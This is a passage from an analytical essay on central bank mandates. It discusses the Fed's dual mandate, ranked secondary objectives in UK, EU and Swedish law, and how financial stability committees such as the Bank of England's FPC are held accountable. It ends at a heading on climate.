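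She proposed four amendments. One would have kept the employment goal, and another would have renamed the bill the "Ignore High Employment Act". A third would have required monthly employment figures by race, sex and place, and the fourth would have required a Fed study of how AI might affect jobs. The proposal for monthly figures bears most directly on accountability because it would have protected the data that outsiders need to criticise the Fed, even though it wouldn't have set the Fed's goals.

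Her argument about the Fed's independence has some force. An elected government has its own ways to create jobs, but has given the central bank the strongest short-term influence on spending. If the law then holds the bank responsible for inflation alone, its officials, like teachers paid by test scores, have an incentive to neglect whatever is not measured.

Other defenders appeal to results. Konczal (2025), a former economic adviser in the Biden White House, told the task force that American outcomes after the pandemic "far surpassed" those of comparable countries. Juan Vargas, the task force's senior Democrat, made the narrower claim that the dual mandate had not stopped the Fed from bringing inflation down substantially while avoiding a recession that many had thought inevitable (Rev, *House Financial Services Hearing*). Vargas's claim is easier to defend because it requires only that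 having two goals did not make disinflation impossible. Konczal's comparison cannot show what the mandate did, since the United States differs from other rich countries in too many other ways.

### Would one goal change anything?

In May 2026, a week after the committee's vote, the Congressional Research Service published an updated assessment that partly supports both sides. It accepts that a single goal would make the Fed easier to evaluate, because Congress could ask whether the Fed had hit its inflation target and, if not, why not. With two goals, officials may be trading one off against the other, and the employment goal has no numerical target.

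The Research Service is much less sure that interest rates would be different if the Fed had only one goal. A central bank that targets only inflation still has to watch the labour market, because a shortage of workers today can mean higher prices next year. A bank with two goals has little reason to keep favouring jobs if it accepts that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment doesn't last. The Fed had its present mandate in the early 1980s, when it fought inflation despite high unemployment. Inflation excluding food and energy stayed near 2 per cent from 1992 until April 2021. The Research Service attributes the late rise in interest rates in 2022 mainly to a mistaken forecast, and in its figures for other countries it finds no clear advantage for economies whose central banks have a single goal.

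These two conclusions are hard to reconcile. The Fed has had an inflation target since 2012, so Congress can already ask whether the Fed hit it. The second question is the hard one. A chairman with one goal could still give Mervyn King's answer, that a faster return to target would have caused a recession. The only defense he would lose is that the law told him to protect jobs for their own sake.

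Recent decisions show how much remains hidden. Since 2025 the Fed has faced price rises caused by tariffs and the war in Iran. Jonas says the goals conflicted in late 2025 and early 2026, with employment growing weakly and inflation no longer falling. At least until May 2026, when the Research Service was writing, the Fed treated the price rises as one-off events that did not yet require higher interest rates.

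The committee may have made that choice because it expected inflation to fade without help, a forecast that could turn out wrong. Or it may have accepted extra inflation to protect jobs, which would be a choice between its goals. The Research Service says it is unknown whether a Fed with a single goal would have acted differently. A legislator would want to know which explanation was true, but under the present law the Fed can offer a mixture of the two.

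### How Warsh describes the mandate

Kevin Warsh, who became Chairman in May 2026, has not asked Congress to give the Fed a single goal in his main public statements. In July, his *Semiannual Monetary Policy Report to the Congress* (Warsh, 2026) described the mandate as "full employment and price stability". He called reporting to Congress a wise obligation that keeps the Fed accountable, and said it belonged together with the Fed's independence.

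This reporting has an advantage over the British open letter because it takes place whether or not inflation is on target, and because members of both parties can question the Chairman in public.

Warsh puts inflation first for now because he believes the labour market is already "broadly consistent with full employment". At the Fed's annual conference at Jackson Hole in August, when inflation on the Fed's preferred index was 3.7 per cent, he said that the Fed's "predominant focus right now should be on prices", according to Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh finally threw Wall Street some crumbs on what he's thinking*.

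The Fed raised rates by a quarter of a point in September and held them at 3.75 to 4 per cent in October. Warsh (2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*) said the October decision supported the "dual mandate", and that the committee had spent most of its meeting on "the price stability side of our remit". He also announced that one of the committee's eight meetings in 2027 would deal only with long-term strategy. A task force is reviewing the Fed's approach to inflation, so the Fed may revise its standard again.

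None of this shows what Warsh would do if the two goals conflicted. By his account, unemployment is low and inflation is high, so a bank with either kind of mandate would keep policy fairly tight.

His statements do show how much a numerical target matters for accountability. At Jackson Hole he said that responsibility for "65 months of sustained, elevated inflation sits squarely with the central bank". He could count the months because the Fed had published an inflation target, and anyone could check his count. On employment, he could only say he believed conditions were about right.

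Pressley tested Warsh on that goal at the July hearing. She asked for the same rigour on behalf of Black workers and told him that this was "already a part of your mandate" (*Pressley Urges Federal Reserve Chair Warsh to Address Black Workers Unemployment Crisis*, Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley, 2026). Warsh promised to do what the Fed could for American workers "no matter their background". She began to ask for something more focused, but her time ran out, and Hill invited Warsh to answer in writing.

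## What changes when the law ranks one goal above the others?

The Federal Reserve interprets its mandate in a way that comes close to ranking two goals that Congress left equal. In Britain, the euro area and Sweden, the law itself puts price stability first. This is a middle course between a single goal and several equal ones, because the central bank must also take account of jobs or the government's other economic aims, but only where this does not compromise price stability. British and European lawyers have not settled what the lower goal requires officials to do.

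### The words that set the order

Section 11 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* puts the government's economic policy second with the words "subject to that". In his letter of May 1997, Gordon Brown had used "without prejudice to", the phrase in the Maastricht Treaty. Salib and Ghazaleh could not establish why the wording changed, but they think the most convincing reason is that "subject to" stresses more strongly that growth and employment come second. MPs read it that way, and one complained that the control of inflation "appears to be the god on all occasions". However, the government lawyers who draft British bills list both phrases among "potentially vague words".

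Article 127 of the EU treaty keeps the older phrase, requiring the ECB to "support the general economic policies in the Union" without prejudice to price stability. Those policies serve aims ranging from full employment to scientific progress.

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, has had a written ranking of its goals only since January 2023. The law, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om Sveriges riksbank* (2022), makes low and stable inflation the overriding goal. Without neglecting that goal, the bank must also contribute to balanced development of production and employment. The previous Act did not mention production or employment, although the documents that accompanied it through parliament did. Riksbank (2023), an article on the new law, concludes that the added words have no practical significance for the bank's strategy, because the bank already took account of both.

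The Swedish law made a larger change to who sets the inflation target. The Riksbank proposes the target and parliament must approve it, much as Pollock would like Congress to approve the Fed's. If parliament refuses, the previous target stays in force.

A review of Australia's central bank recommended a dual mandate of price stability and full employment, and parliament put this into law without ranking the two. An Australian official who accepts more inflation to save jobs can say that the law lets the board weigh one goal against the other. A British official who does the same has to argue that she is still maintaining price stability, because British law ranks that goal first.

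### Two sets of bonds

Suppose inflation is 1 per cent, the target is 2 per cent, and a central bank decides to buy €10 billion of company bonds. Its purchases make borrowing cheaper for the firms that issue the bonds, so they invest more and inflation rises. The bank can buy set A, issued by a broad mix of large companies, or set B, issued by homebuilders. Both sets would raise inflation by the same amount and carry the same risk of loss. The government wants more homes, so buying set B would support its economic policy.

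If the secondary goal is a *tie-breaker*, the bank must buy set B. The bank considers that goal only when it is already acting to stabilise prices, and uses it only to choose between measures that would do so equally well.

The goal could instead be a *duty to act* wherever prices are not harmed. The bank must again buy set B, but its duty continues after inflation has returned to target. Suppose it still holds bonds like those in set A from an earlier purchase. It could sell them and buy set B with the proceeds without changing inflation. A bank with a duty to act must make this swap, but a bank with only a tie-breaker has no grounds to, because it doesn't need to make any decision to keep prices stable.

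On the weakest reading, the goal is a *permission*. The bank may buy set B or make the swap, but it may also ignore the government's housing policy.

| Reading of the secondary goal | Inflation is too low and both sets would raise it equally | Inflation is on target and the bank could swap A for B | Inflation is too low and B would raise it less than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaker | Must buy B | No ground to swap | Must buy A |
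| Duty to act | Must buy B | Must swap | Must buy A |
| Permission | May buy either | May swap | Must buy A |

All three readings give the same answer when set B is worse for prices. But the bank may be able to make up the difference by buying more of set B. If €11 billion of set B would raise inflation as much as €10 billion of set A, the two purchases are equally good for prices, although buying set B puts another €1 billion at risk.

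Whether this counts as a tie depends on what else the law requires the bank to consider. The Riksbank may buy company bonds for monetary policy only on "exceptional grounds". It must also keep the costs and risks to public finances in reasonable proportion to the result. If several measures would achieve essentially the same thing, the bank should choose the least risky one for public finances, according to the documents behind the Act, as cited in the Riksbank article. That would favour the smaller purchase of set A, whatever the government thought about housing.

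Ties like these matter more than they did when central banks relied on a single interest rate, which is the same for every industry. Central banks now also buy bonds and lend on special terms, so two packages of measures can have the same effect on inflation but very different effects on particular industries.

### What the lawyers concluded

Salib and Ghazaleh accept that the Bank of England can at least use its secondary goal as a tie-breaker. On a narrow reading, it can do no more, because the government's policies only influence measures that the Bank is taking for price stability anyway. They prefer a broader reading, in which the secondary goal has "a life of its own".

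Their argument is based on how Parliament drafts laws. If Parliament had wanted a weaker duty, it could have told the Bank to "have regard to" the government's policies, or said that the second goal applied only while the Bank was pursuing the first. Parliament set the latter limit for the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. The Authority's secondary goal of promoting competition applies only when it is advancing its main goals.

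Even on the broad reading, the Bank may support only economic policy, so foreign policy alone would not justify acting. It must use its monetary policy tools and must not put price stability at risk. Within those limits, Salib and Ghazaleh say the Bank should "consider acting", which is more than a permission but less than a duty to act. The Bank would have to consider swapping set A for set B but could decide against it.

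The ECB's lawyers reached a similar view in *The mandate of the ECB* (Ioannidis, Hlásková Murphy and Zilioli, 2021), a staff paper that does not bind the bank. They say that if two options are equally good for prices and alike in other relevant respects, the ECB must choose the one that better supports economic policy. They also find it more plausible that this secondary goal can justify a measure by itself, provided the measure does not harm price stability, than that the ECB may pursue it only while also acting on prices.

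They give two main reasons. First, the treaty says the ECB "shall" support economic policies, which is the language of obligation. Second, it says which goal takes priority in a conflict, and they take this to imply that the bank can pursue the secondary goal separately. The second reason is weaker, because the treaty would need a rule about conflicts even if the secondary goal were only a tie-breaker between measures aimed at prices. The bank could still have to choose between one measure that was better for inflation and another that was better for jobs.

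No EU court had tested the question when they wrote, and the ECB had never explicitly relied on the secondary goal as the legal basis for a monetary policy measure.

The wording suggests that the secondary goal is a duty, not only a permission. The Swedish law says the bank "shall" contribute to production and employment, and the British Act makes supporting economic policy an objective. In practice, though, a duty so vague that nobody can tell when officials have breached it leaves them about as free as a permission would.

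### How slow can a return to target be?

The choice of bonds matters much less to most people than how quickly the bank brings inflation back to target after a shock. Ranking price stability first favours a quick return only if the law treats a slower one as worse for price stability.

In the earlier example of a 3-point oil shock, a one-year deadline forces the bank to accept the deepest fall in output. With a two-year deadline, any first-year inflation rate is compatible with the price goal, as long as people still expect 2 per cent in the second year. Under a strict tie-breaker, the bank must then choose the rate that is best for output, so it lets inflation rise to 5 per cent and keeps output at its normal level.

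A strict ranking therefore pushes the bank to one extreme or the other, depending on the deadline. Real central banks usually choose something in between. They can justify this under a ranked mandate by arguing that 5 per cent inflation would make people doubt the target, which would harm price stability later. The Riksbank, for example, says it may need to bring inflation back to target rather quickly if confidence in the target is at risk. But to check this argument, outsiders have to judge how much inflation the public would have tolerated, and officials can always say that a little more would have been dangerous.

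British ministers and peers disagreed at the start about how strictly the law ranked the Bank of England's goals. In January 1998, Alistair Darling, then a Treasury minister, told MPs that after a violent shock the Bank would have to consider growth and employment when deciding how fast to reach its inflation target. The following year, a House of Lords committee read the law more strictly, taking the words "subject to that" to imply that the Bank could not balance inflation against output even in the short term. The committee asked the Chancellor to state definitively what the words meant, but according to Salib and Ghazaleh he never did.

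### A list of aims in no order

For its first two decades, the ECB said very little about its secondary goal. For their 2022 article *What to Do with the ECB's Secondary Mandate*, van 't Klooster and de Boer searched more than 2,500 speeches that members of the ECB's Governing Council gave between 1997 and 2020. The term "primary objective" appeared in 441 of them, while only 10 explicitly mentioned a secondary objective.

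They also obtained an internal note from January 2002 that helps explain the silence. According to the note, monetary policy could not raise employment for long, so the ECB could best support growth and jobs by keeping prices stable. If that is right, the secondary goal adds nothing to the primary one. The argument is reasonable for average employment, but a bank cannot use it to choose between two sets of bonds that have the same effect on prices.

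In 2021 the ECB began naming some of the EU's aims in its strategy, including full employment and environmental protection. It left out scientific and technological advance without explaining why. Suppose the ECB could also buy a set C, from companies that do a lot of research, with the same effect on inflation as sets A and B. The treaty does not rank research against housing, so the ECB would have to decide which matters more.

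Van 't Klooster and de Boer see a paradox in the ECB's secondary aims. The ECB is legally bound to pursue them, which board member Frank Elderson called "a duty, not an option", but they are too vague to guide its decisions. It may also only support economic policy, not make its own. If it chooses research over housing, it comes close to making economic policy without having been elected.

Under one proposal, the Council, where national ministers meet, and the European Parliament would say which aims matter for monetary policy. The Council could do this in the economic guidelines it already issues. The Parliament could use its yearly resolution on the ECB's annual report, then question the bank's president about it at the quarterly hearings. This guidance would not be binding, because the treaty forbids the ECB to take instructions. The ECB would still decide how to act on it, but would have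 to explain its decision.

The ECB's lawyers agree that the bank should generally defer to the priorities of elected institutions. But Ioannidis and colleagues also suggest considering how close a policy is to the ECB's own expertise, how precisely others have defined it, how much it contributes to the EU's aims, and whether it serves aims that apply to all EU institutions. They leave the final choice to the Governing Council. With so many criteria and no weights, the Council could probably justify most choices it wanted to make.

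Britain already has political guidance of this kind in the Chancellor's yearly remit, but the aims listed there have no order or figures either.

Sweden's law has a shorter list of secondary goals, production and employment, but the list has not kept other aims out. In its climate report, the Riksbank (2023) argues that climate policy can count as part of the general economic policy it must support, because the documents behind the Act refer to the ECB's wider goals.

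A parliament can check whether inflation was 2 per cent. To show that a bank had neglected its secondary goal of supporting the government's aims, the parliament would have to prove that another measure would have done more for those aims and been just as good for prices. Most of the evidence on prices would come from the bank's own staff. If an official didn't want to buy the assets that would best support the government's aims, she could say that buying them would be slightly less effective for prices, and few outsiders could prove her wrong.

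### When the goals openly conflict

Defenders of ranking can fairly reply that it at least settles open conflicts. Suppose inflation is 4 per cent and a minister wants lower interest rates to help housebuilders. If the governor believes a cut would keep inflation above target for longer than price stability allows, she can refuse and cite the law. Charlie Bean, then the Bank of England's chief economist, said in 2003 that the ranking helped protect the Bank from such pressure. An Australian governor could refuse too, but would have to defend her own view of how to balance the two goals.

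The ranking also limits what ministers can write in the remit. The Lords committee of 1999 said that a Chancellor who wanted to downgrade price stability would need to amend the Act. Salib and Ghazaleh add that a Chancellor could not use the remit to bring in a dual mandate "by the backdoor". They cite the legal scholar Rosa Lastra, who thinks a central bank is easier to hold to account for its performance when it has a single, narrowly defined goal. If the law must contain several goals, she recommends ranking them clearly.

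This protection works only if the bank admits that its goals conflict, rather than presenting the choice between them as a question of timing. Mervyn King said in 2012 that inflation-targeting and dual-mandate central banks had come to behave so similarly that there was "little steam" left in the debate about which mandate was better.

Gordon Brown evidently thought the ranking still mattered. As Chancellor he defended it to MPs, but he later wrote in his memoirs that Treasury lawyers had advised him in 1997 against giving the Bank of England two primary objectives, like the Fed's, because it would be too difficult legally. In 2020, during the pandemic, he called for a dual mandate again and wanted the Bank to announce that interest rates would not rise until employment had returned to its earlier level. Under the 1998 Act, the Bank could make that promise only with an exception in case inflation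 threatened to stay above target. With two equal goals, it could have argued that no exception was needed.

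## Should the same body also guard financial stability?

Until 2007, many central bankers thought that keeping inflation low and steady was the best thing they could do for the financial system. The 1998 law that gave the Bank of England its inflation goal also moved the supervision of banks to a separate regulator. Inflation then stayed within a point of target for almost ten years. A few months after the first open letter, depositors queued outside Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, to withdraw their savings. By the end of 2008, the government had bought large stakes in some of the country's biggest banks.

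The trouble had not shown up in consumer prices because an inflation index covers food, fuel and haircuts, but not how much banks have borrowed or how likely their customers are to default. Stable prices may even have made things worse, since lenders who expect steady growth and low inflation are willing to take more risk. Tax Research UK's *Mark Carney admits Bank of England independence has failed* (2015), a critical blog post, quotes Carney, then the Bank's Governor, as saying that "price stability was no guarantee of financial stability". He thought a healthy focus on inflation had become "a dangerous distraction".

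Governments responded by giving many central banks a second job, macroprudential policy, which means setting rules to keep the financial system as a whole from failing. These rules include limits on large mortgages and requirements for banks to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A macroprudential authority considers whether individual banks are sound, as an ordinary bank supervisor does, and also what would happen if every bank sold the same assets on the same day.

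### Nothing to count

Financial stability has no equivalent of the 2 per cent inflation target. Wilkins (2026) notes in *Central Bank Independence* that inflation figures arrive every month, so a central bank can explain a miss while it is still happening, whereas weaknesses in the financial system can take years to produce losses. Success is also "often counterfactual", because it consists of crises that didn't happen. Wilkins sits on the Bank of England's stability committee but was giving her own views.

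A decade without a financial crisis could mean that officials prevented one, that they were lucky, or that they were so strict that sound borrowers couldn't get loans. Crises are so rare that counting them over one official's career can't show which explanation is right.

Officials can measure things that tend to precede a crisis, such as rapid growth in lending. But lending also grows quickly when a country has good investments to make, so a fixed limit would sometimes stop a healthy expansion. And if the limit applied only to banks, other lenders would take over the business. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025) asks the Bank of England to keep developing a set of indicators but doesn't say what value any of them should have.

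Officials also have to choose how much safety to aim for. Suppose a crisis costs half of one year's output, and an extra percentage point of bank capital makes loans more expensive, which costs the economy 0.12 per cent of output a year. If the extra capital lowers the yearly chance of a crisis from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent, it saves an average of 0.1 per cent of output a year, which is less than it costs. If it lowers the chance to 1.7 per cent, it saves 0.15 per cent and is worth having. No one can observe the difference between 1.8 and 1.7 per cent, so officials have to rely on models, and outsiders who dislike the result have to argue about the models.

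### The British committee

Parliament gave the Bank of England a statutory stability objective in 2009 and strengthened it in the Financial Services Act 2012. Under the amended *Bank of England Act 1998*, the Bank's objective is to "protect and enhance" the stability of the UK financial system. The 2012 law also returned bank supervision to the Bank and set up the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which works alongside the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) that sets interest rates.

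The FPC normally has thirteen members, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee*. Six are Bank officials: the Governor, four deputy governors and an executive director. The Chancellor chooses five outsiders. The other two are the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, and a Treasury official who cannot vote.

The committee's main duty is to find, monitor and reduce risks to the system as a whole. The Act's examples include connections between institutions and "unsustainable levels of leverage, debt or credit growth". Subject to that duty, the FPC must support the government's economic policy, in the same words as the MPC's secondary objective. But the FPC has an extra constraint, because the Act doesn't require or authorise it to do anything that it thinks would seriously damage the financial sector's ability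 to contribute to growth in the medium or long term. This limits how far the committee can restrict finance to make the system safer, although the committee itself judges when the damage would be too great.

Its strongest power is to direct the two regulators of financial firms, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority (which is part of the Bank). They must comply as soon as reasonably practicable. A direction can apply to a class of firms but not to a named one, and it can't specify the exact means or timing. It can require only the types of measure that the Treasury has approved by order, normally with the consent of both Houses of Parliament.

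The FPC can also make recommendations to the two regulators on a "comply or explain" basis, which means a regulator that doesn't act must explain why. It can make recommendations to anyone else, including the Treasury, but the Act doesn't oblige them to reply. When it uses most of its powers, the committee must publish its reasons and, if practicable, estimate the costs and benefits.

The law treats the two committees differently where accountability is concerned:

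| | Monetary Policy Committee | Financial Policy Committee |
|---|---|---|
| First goal | Price stability | Financial stability |
| Who makes the goal precise? | The Treasury, which sets 2% inflation | No one. The Treasury makes recommendations, which the committee may decline with reasons |
| Must the Bank publish each member's vote? | Yes | No |
| When must it explain itself? | After each meeting, and in an open letter when inflation is too far from target | After each meeting, and in two stability reports a year |
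| Who assesses the result? | Anyone can compare inflation with the target | The committee must assess its own success in each report |

The Treasury has a weaker role in defining financial stability because there is no numerical target for it. The Chancellor's letter to the FPC describes the purposes of stability, such as keeping payments, lending and insurance going, and lists risks to consider. The committee must reply to each recommendation in writing, and the Treasury must publish the reply.

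The Governor and the Chancellor must meet after each stability report, and the Treasury must publish a record within six weeks unless it thinks that would be against the public interest. They met on 26 February 2026 to discuss the December 2025 report, and the Treasury published the record on 16 July, twenty weeks later. HM Treasury's *Meeting minutes* (2026) show little questioning by the Chancellor, who "noted" the report's release and its assessment of the risks.

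### Thirteen per cent instead of fourteen

A recent decision shows how hard the FPC is to judge. In its November 2025 remit, the Treasury welcomed the committee's review of how much capital banks need and asked for the "optimal balance" of resilience, growth and competitiveness. The following month, the committee lowered its capital benchmark for the banking system from about 14 per cent of risk-weighted assets to about 13 per cent. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025), which reported the decision, also said that risks to financial stability had risen during the year.

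The committee had an argument for this, even though it looks like giving a minister what she wanted. Banks' assets had become less risky on average since the first assessment in 2015, some banks had become less important to the system, and regulators had become better at measuring risk. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, which reaffirmed the benchmark in July 2026, explains that the committee had tried to maximise long-run growth by weighing the cost of more expensive loans against the benefit of fewer and milder crises.

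Sözcü's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası'ndan piyasalara uyarı geldi* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the committee announced reforms that would lower the largest banks' requirements by about half a percentage point in normal times, but said that going further would weaken the system and put long-run growth at risk. Banks had asked for more, so the committee can resist pressure from them, though it has to defend its refusal with a model. If 13 per cent is too low, the people who chose it will probably have left before anybody finds out.

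### One instrument per goal

The economist Jan Tinbergen showed that a government needs at least as many instruments as it has targets. Taylor points out that this is a theorem of linear algebra. With one unknown, a policymaker can usually solve one equation but not two.

Suppose inflation is on target but credit is growing 4 points a year too fast. Raising the interest rate by 1 point lowers credit growth by 1 point and inflation by half a point. A central bank with only this instrument could raise rates by 4 points, which would fix credit growth but push inflation 2 points below target. It could also leave rates alone and let credit keep growing too fast, or raise them by less than 4 points and miss both targets.

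Now the bank also has a second instrument, extra capital requirements. Each additional point lowers credit growth by 2.5 points and inflation by 0.25 points. If the bank raises capital requirements by 2 points and cuts the interest rate by 1 point, the effects on inflation cancel out and credit growth falls by 4 points. If capital requirements affected credit and inflation in the same proportions as interest rates do, having both instruments would be no better than having one.

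One committee could work out the settings for both instruments, perhaps more easily than two could, and Tinbergen's rule doesn't require a separate committee for each. But separate committees let outsiders judge each by its own standard. If one group of officials controlled both instruments, it could excuse high inflation by pointing to fragile banks, and a credit boom by pointing to weak inflation. An MPC that doesn't set capital rules has less room to make such excuses. Paul Tucker would give an agency several missions only if each had its own objective and committee, a condition the British arrangement closely matches.

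The separation isn't complete, because the Governor and three deputies sit on both committees, with four of the MPC's nine votes and four of the FPC's twelve. Sharing members helps each committee anticipate the other's decisions, as in the example, where raising capital requirements called for a cut in interest rates. The Treasury also asks the FPC to record how it has taken the MPC's policy and forecasts into account. But because the same Governor chairs both committees, a critic may find it hard to tell whether a concern about banks has influenced his vote on interest rates.

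### Sweden leans against the wind

Sweden tried to restrain household debt with the interest rate. Svensson's *A simple cost-benefit analysis of using monetary policy for financial stability purposes* reports that in June 2010 the country's central bank, the Riksbank, forecast inflation below target and unemployment well above what it thought sustainable. Either forecast would normally be a reason to keep rates low. But the bank raised its rate from 0.25 per cent to 2 per cent over the following year, partly because it worried about household borrowing. Economists call raising rates for this reason "leaning against the wind".

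Lars Svensson, whose work on inflation targets contributed to the theory of central bank incentives, was a deputy governor of the Riksbank at the time. He voted against the policy and left the board in 2013. In *Why Leaning Against the Wind Is the Wrong Monetary Policy for Sweden* (Svensson 2014), he argued that the policy had left inflation far below target and unemployment "arguably" as much as 1.2 percentage points higher than necessary.

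A small rise in unemployment can be worth accepting to avoid a crisis, so Svensson's argument depends on how much the policy reduced that risk. If a crisis would raise unemployment by 5 points, a policy that raises it by 1.2 points for the same length of time breaks even only if it lowers the chance of a crisis by 24 percentage points. Svensson said the Riksbank's own calculations showed that higher rates had a tiny effect on the chance and depth of a crisis.

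Leaning may even have increased the real burden of debt. Svensson (2014), in *Inflation Targeting and "Leaning against the Wind"*, argued that households' debt burden had grown because inflation had been much lower than they expected. A Swedish family that owed 1 million kronor and expected prices and wages to rise by 2 per cent a year would expect inflation to reduce the debt's real value by about 6 per cent in three years. If prices didn't rise at all, the family would get none of that reduction.

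The Riksbank had a reasonable defence of its early decisions. Sweden's economy was recovering quickly in 2010, and few people foresaw how badly the euro area's debt crisis would hurt Swedish exports. The bank also had no other tool, because a separate regulator, Finansinspektionen, set limits on mortgages. In a speech, Jansson (2014), another deputy governor, described the wider question as how far interest rates should complement macroprudential policy in preventing financial imbalances. He said the Riksbank was one of few central banks to have said explicitly that it took such risks into account.

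There is also a general case for leaning. A mortgage cap binds only the lenders it covers, while a higher interest rate affects nearly everyone who borrows. Jeremy Stein, then a Federal Reserve governor, made this point in 2013 when he said that monetary policy "gets in all of the cracks". This is a good reason to use interest rates when risky lending has moved beyond regulators' reach, but it doesn't fit Sweden very well, because most of the debt there was ordinary mortgages from banks that Finansinspektionen already regulated. Svensson's *Monetary policy and employment* recommended mortgage caps and changes to tax rules instead.

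Svensson was defending his own votes, and his figure of 1.2 points is the top of his range and depends on a guess about what would have happened with lower rates. But the bank later moved in his direction. It began cutting rates at the end of 2011, reached zero in October 2014 and went below zero the following February. The government had meanwhile made Finansinspektionen responsible for macroprudential policy, and in 2016 the regulator began requiring new borrowers with large mortgages to pay them down. Household debt kept rising throughout. Sweden didn't have the banking crisis that the Riksbank feared, but this doesn't show that leaning prevented one or that the fear was groundless.

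The worst feature of the episode for accountability was that the Riksbank could present its concern about debt as part of its inflation mandate. It reasoned that a crash would eventually push inflation and employment off course, so preventing one counted as stabilising them. Over a horizon that long, almost any interest rate is consistent with an inflation target. Still, the published inflation figure let outsiders see that inflation was too low year after year, and Svensson used it effectively.

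### A minister asks about house prices

In New Zealand, the government pressed the central bank to consider housing. House prices rose by about a fifth in the year to early 2021, after the bank cut interest rates almost to zero during the pandemic. The finance minister, Grant Robertson, told the bank that government policy was to support "more sustainable house prices", particularly by discouraging investors so that first-time buyers could afford a home.

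The first part of the instruction required the bank to take the housing policy into account in its financial rules. The bank had already brought back limits on loans to buyers with small deposits. The second part, in the remit, required the committee to assess how its interest rate decisions affected the housing policy. The inflation target and the employment goal didn't change, so house prices didn't become a target for interest rates. The bank had advised the minister beforehand to put housing among its financial duties rather than its monetary ones.

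The advice followed Tinbergen. Unlike an interest rate, a deposit rule can treat an investor buying a fifth house differently from a family buying its first. The minister instead asked the rate-setters to report on a goal they had neither the duty nor the tools to achieve. House prices fell from late 2021 as the bank raised rates to fight inflation, but they would probably have fallen without the instruction, which the government later dropped.

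### Buying bonds while planning to sell them

The Bank of England faced a much harder test in the autumn of 2022, when its two jobs required opposite transactions in the same market. On 22 September, with inflation near 10 per cent, the MPC confirmed that it would start selling some of the government bonds, or gilts, that it had bought to support the economy. Selling gilts lowers their price and raises long-term interest rates, which helps restrain inflation.

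The next day, the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and gilt prices fell sharply. Many pension funds had borrowed to invest in gilts, using gilts as security. As prices fell, lenders demanded more cash, so the funds sold gilts to raise it. Their sales pushed prices down further and led to new demands for cash. By 28 September the Bank thought a large part of the market might stop working.

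The FPC recommended action, and the Bank offered that day to buy long-dated gilts, initially up to £5 billion a day, until 14 October. It also postponed the MPC's gilt sales by about a month. The Bank was fighting the highest inflation in four decades, and the government had just frightened investors by planning to borrow more, so supporting the price of government debt looked like the kind of rescue that independence is meant to prevent.

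To distinguish stability purchases from monetary ones, Wilkins suggests that officials say which mandate they are acting under, keep the purchases targeted and temporary, and have an exit plan. The Bank's 2022 purchases largely met these criteria. It announced their purpose and end date at the start, and bought mainly the kinds of gilt that pension funds were dumping. As the deadline approached, pension funds pleaded for more time, but Andrew Bailey, the Governor, publicly refused. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts in all and had sold them by mid-January 2023.

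The MPC's sales began on 1 November and have continued since. ABC Money's *Bank of England and chancellor cut asset purchase facility ceiling to £482.4bn* (2026) reports that the Bank's holdings fell from a peak of £894.9 billion in January 2022 to £482.4 billion in November 2026. The emergency purchases equalled about 2 per cent of that peak, so they can't have loosened monetary policy much.

The separation still had limits. The MPC had to delay its sales and then avoid long-dated gilts for the rest of the year, so a decision made for stability changed a plan made for inflation. The Bank could also refuse to extend the deadline more easily because the government had begun to reverse its tax cuts. Otherwise, the Bank might have had to choose between another collapse and a longer programme that would have looked like financing the government.

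The FPC faces a harder question about why the funds were so fragile in the first place. It had examined their borrowing in 2018 and identified the risk, but it had no power to direct The Pensions Regulator, which supervised pension schemes and is outside the Bank. In March 2023 the committee recommended that funds hold enough spare assets to survive a rise of about 2.5 percentage points in gilt yields. People noticed the rescue because it was quick and ended on time, but no missed target or open letter had drawn attention to the years of inadequate prevention before it.

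### Could America split the Federal Reserve?

In the United States, the same seven Federal Reserve governors vote on both interest rates and rules for banks. Five presidents of regional Reserve Banks join them in voting on interest rates. Lawyers disagree about whether the governors should be equally independent in both roles.

Skinner, in *The Independence of Central Bank Supervision*, argues that bank supervision should not have the same independence as monetary policy. Supervisors can fine banks and ban individual bankers, which makes their work an ordinary use of state power. Terms such as "safety and soundness" are vague, and unlike price stability, they come with no published models that Congress could check. A single governor, the vice chair for supervision, sets the agenda. Skinner wants to restructure supervision to give elected officials more control. Ben Bernanke's remarks as Fed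 Chairman in 2010 support her view. He said that independence in monetary policy "should not be presumed to extend without qualification" to the Fed's other work.

Skinner also says that monetary policy needs independence because it must often be unpopular, while bank supervision since 2008 has tended to follow each president's agenda: tougher under Obama, lighter under Trump, and concerned with climate risk under Biden. This is good evidence that supervision is less independent than it seems, but weaker evidence that it needs no protection. Telling banks to lend less during a boom is unpopular too, and the benefit may arrive long after the next election, so politicians face much the same temptation that led governments to insulate interest rates.

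In February 2025 President Donald Trump tried to divide the two jobs with an executive order that put the regulations of independent agencies under White House review and exempted only the Fed's monetary policy. In *Can the Federal Reserve Be Split in Two?*, Tarullo (2025), a former Fed governor who led its work on bank regulation, thinks this can't work. He asks how a president would enforce the order. A president could dismiss an official in a government department who disobeyed, but dismissing a Fed governor over a bank rule would also remove someone who votes on interest rates.

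Suppose a president wants lower interest rates, and a governor who opposes them has also voted for strict capital rules. The president could dismiss her and cite the capital rules. If she sued, a court would have to decide which disagreement had led to her dismissal, and Tarullo doubts that it could do so reliably. Every governor would know this when next voting on interest rates. Tarullo concludes that courts should uphold the existing law, under which a president can dismiss a governor only "for cause", whichever part of her job is in dispute.

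If the Supreme Court won't accept that, Tarullo thinks the only way to protect monetary policy may be to take regulation away from the Fed altogether. Skinner also considers structural separation, among other reforms, but for nearly the opposite reason. Separation would make each body's job clearer. But in a panic the Fed has to decide within hours which banks are sound enough to lend to, and it would have to rely on another agency's knowledge of them, as the Bank of England did when depositors began queuing outside Northern Rock.

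## Should climate be among a central bank's goals?

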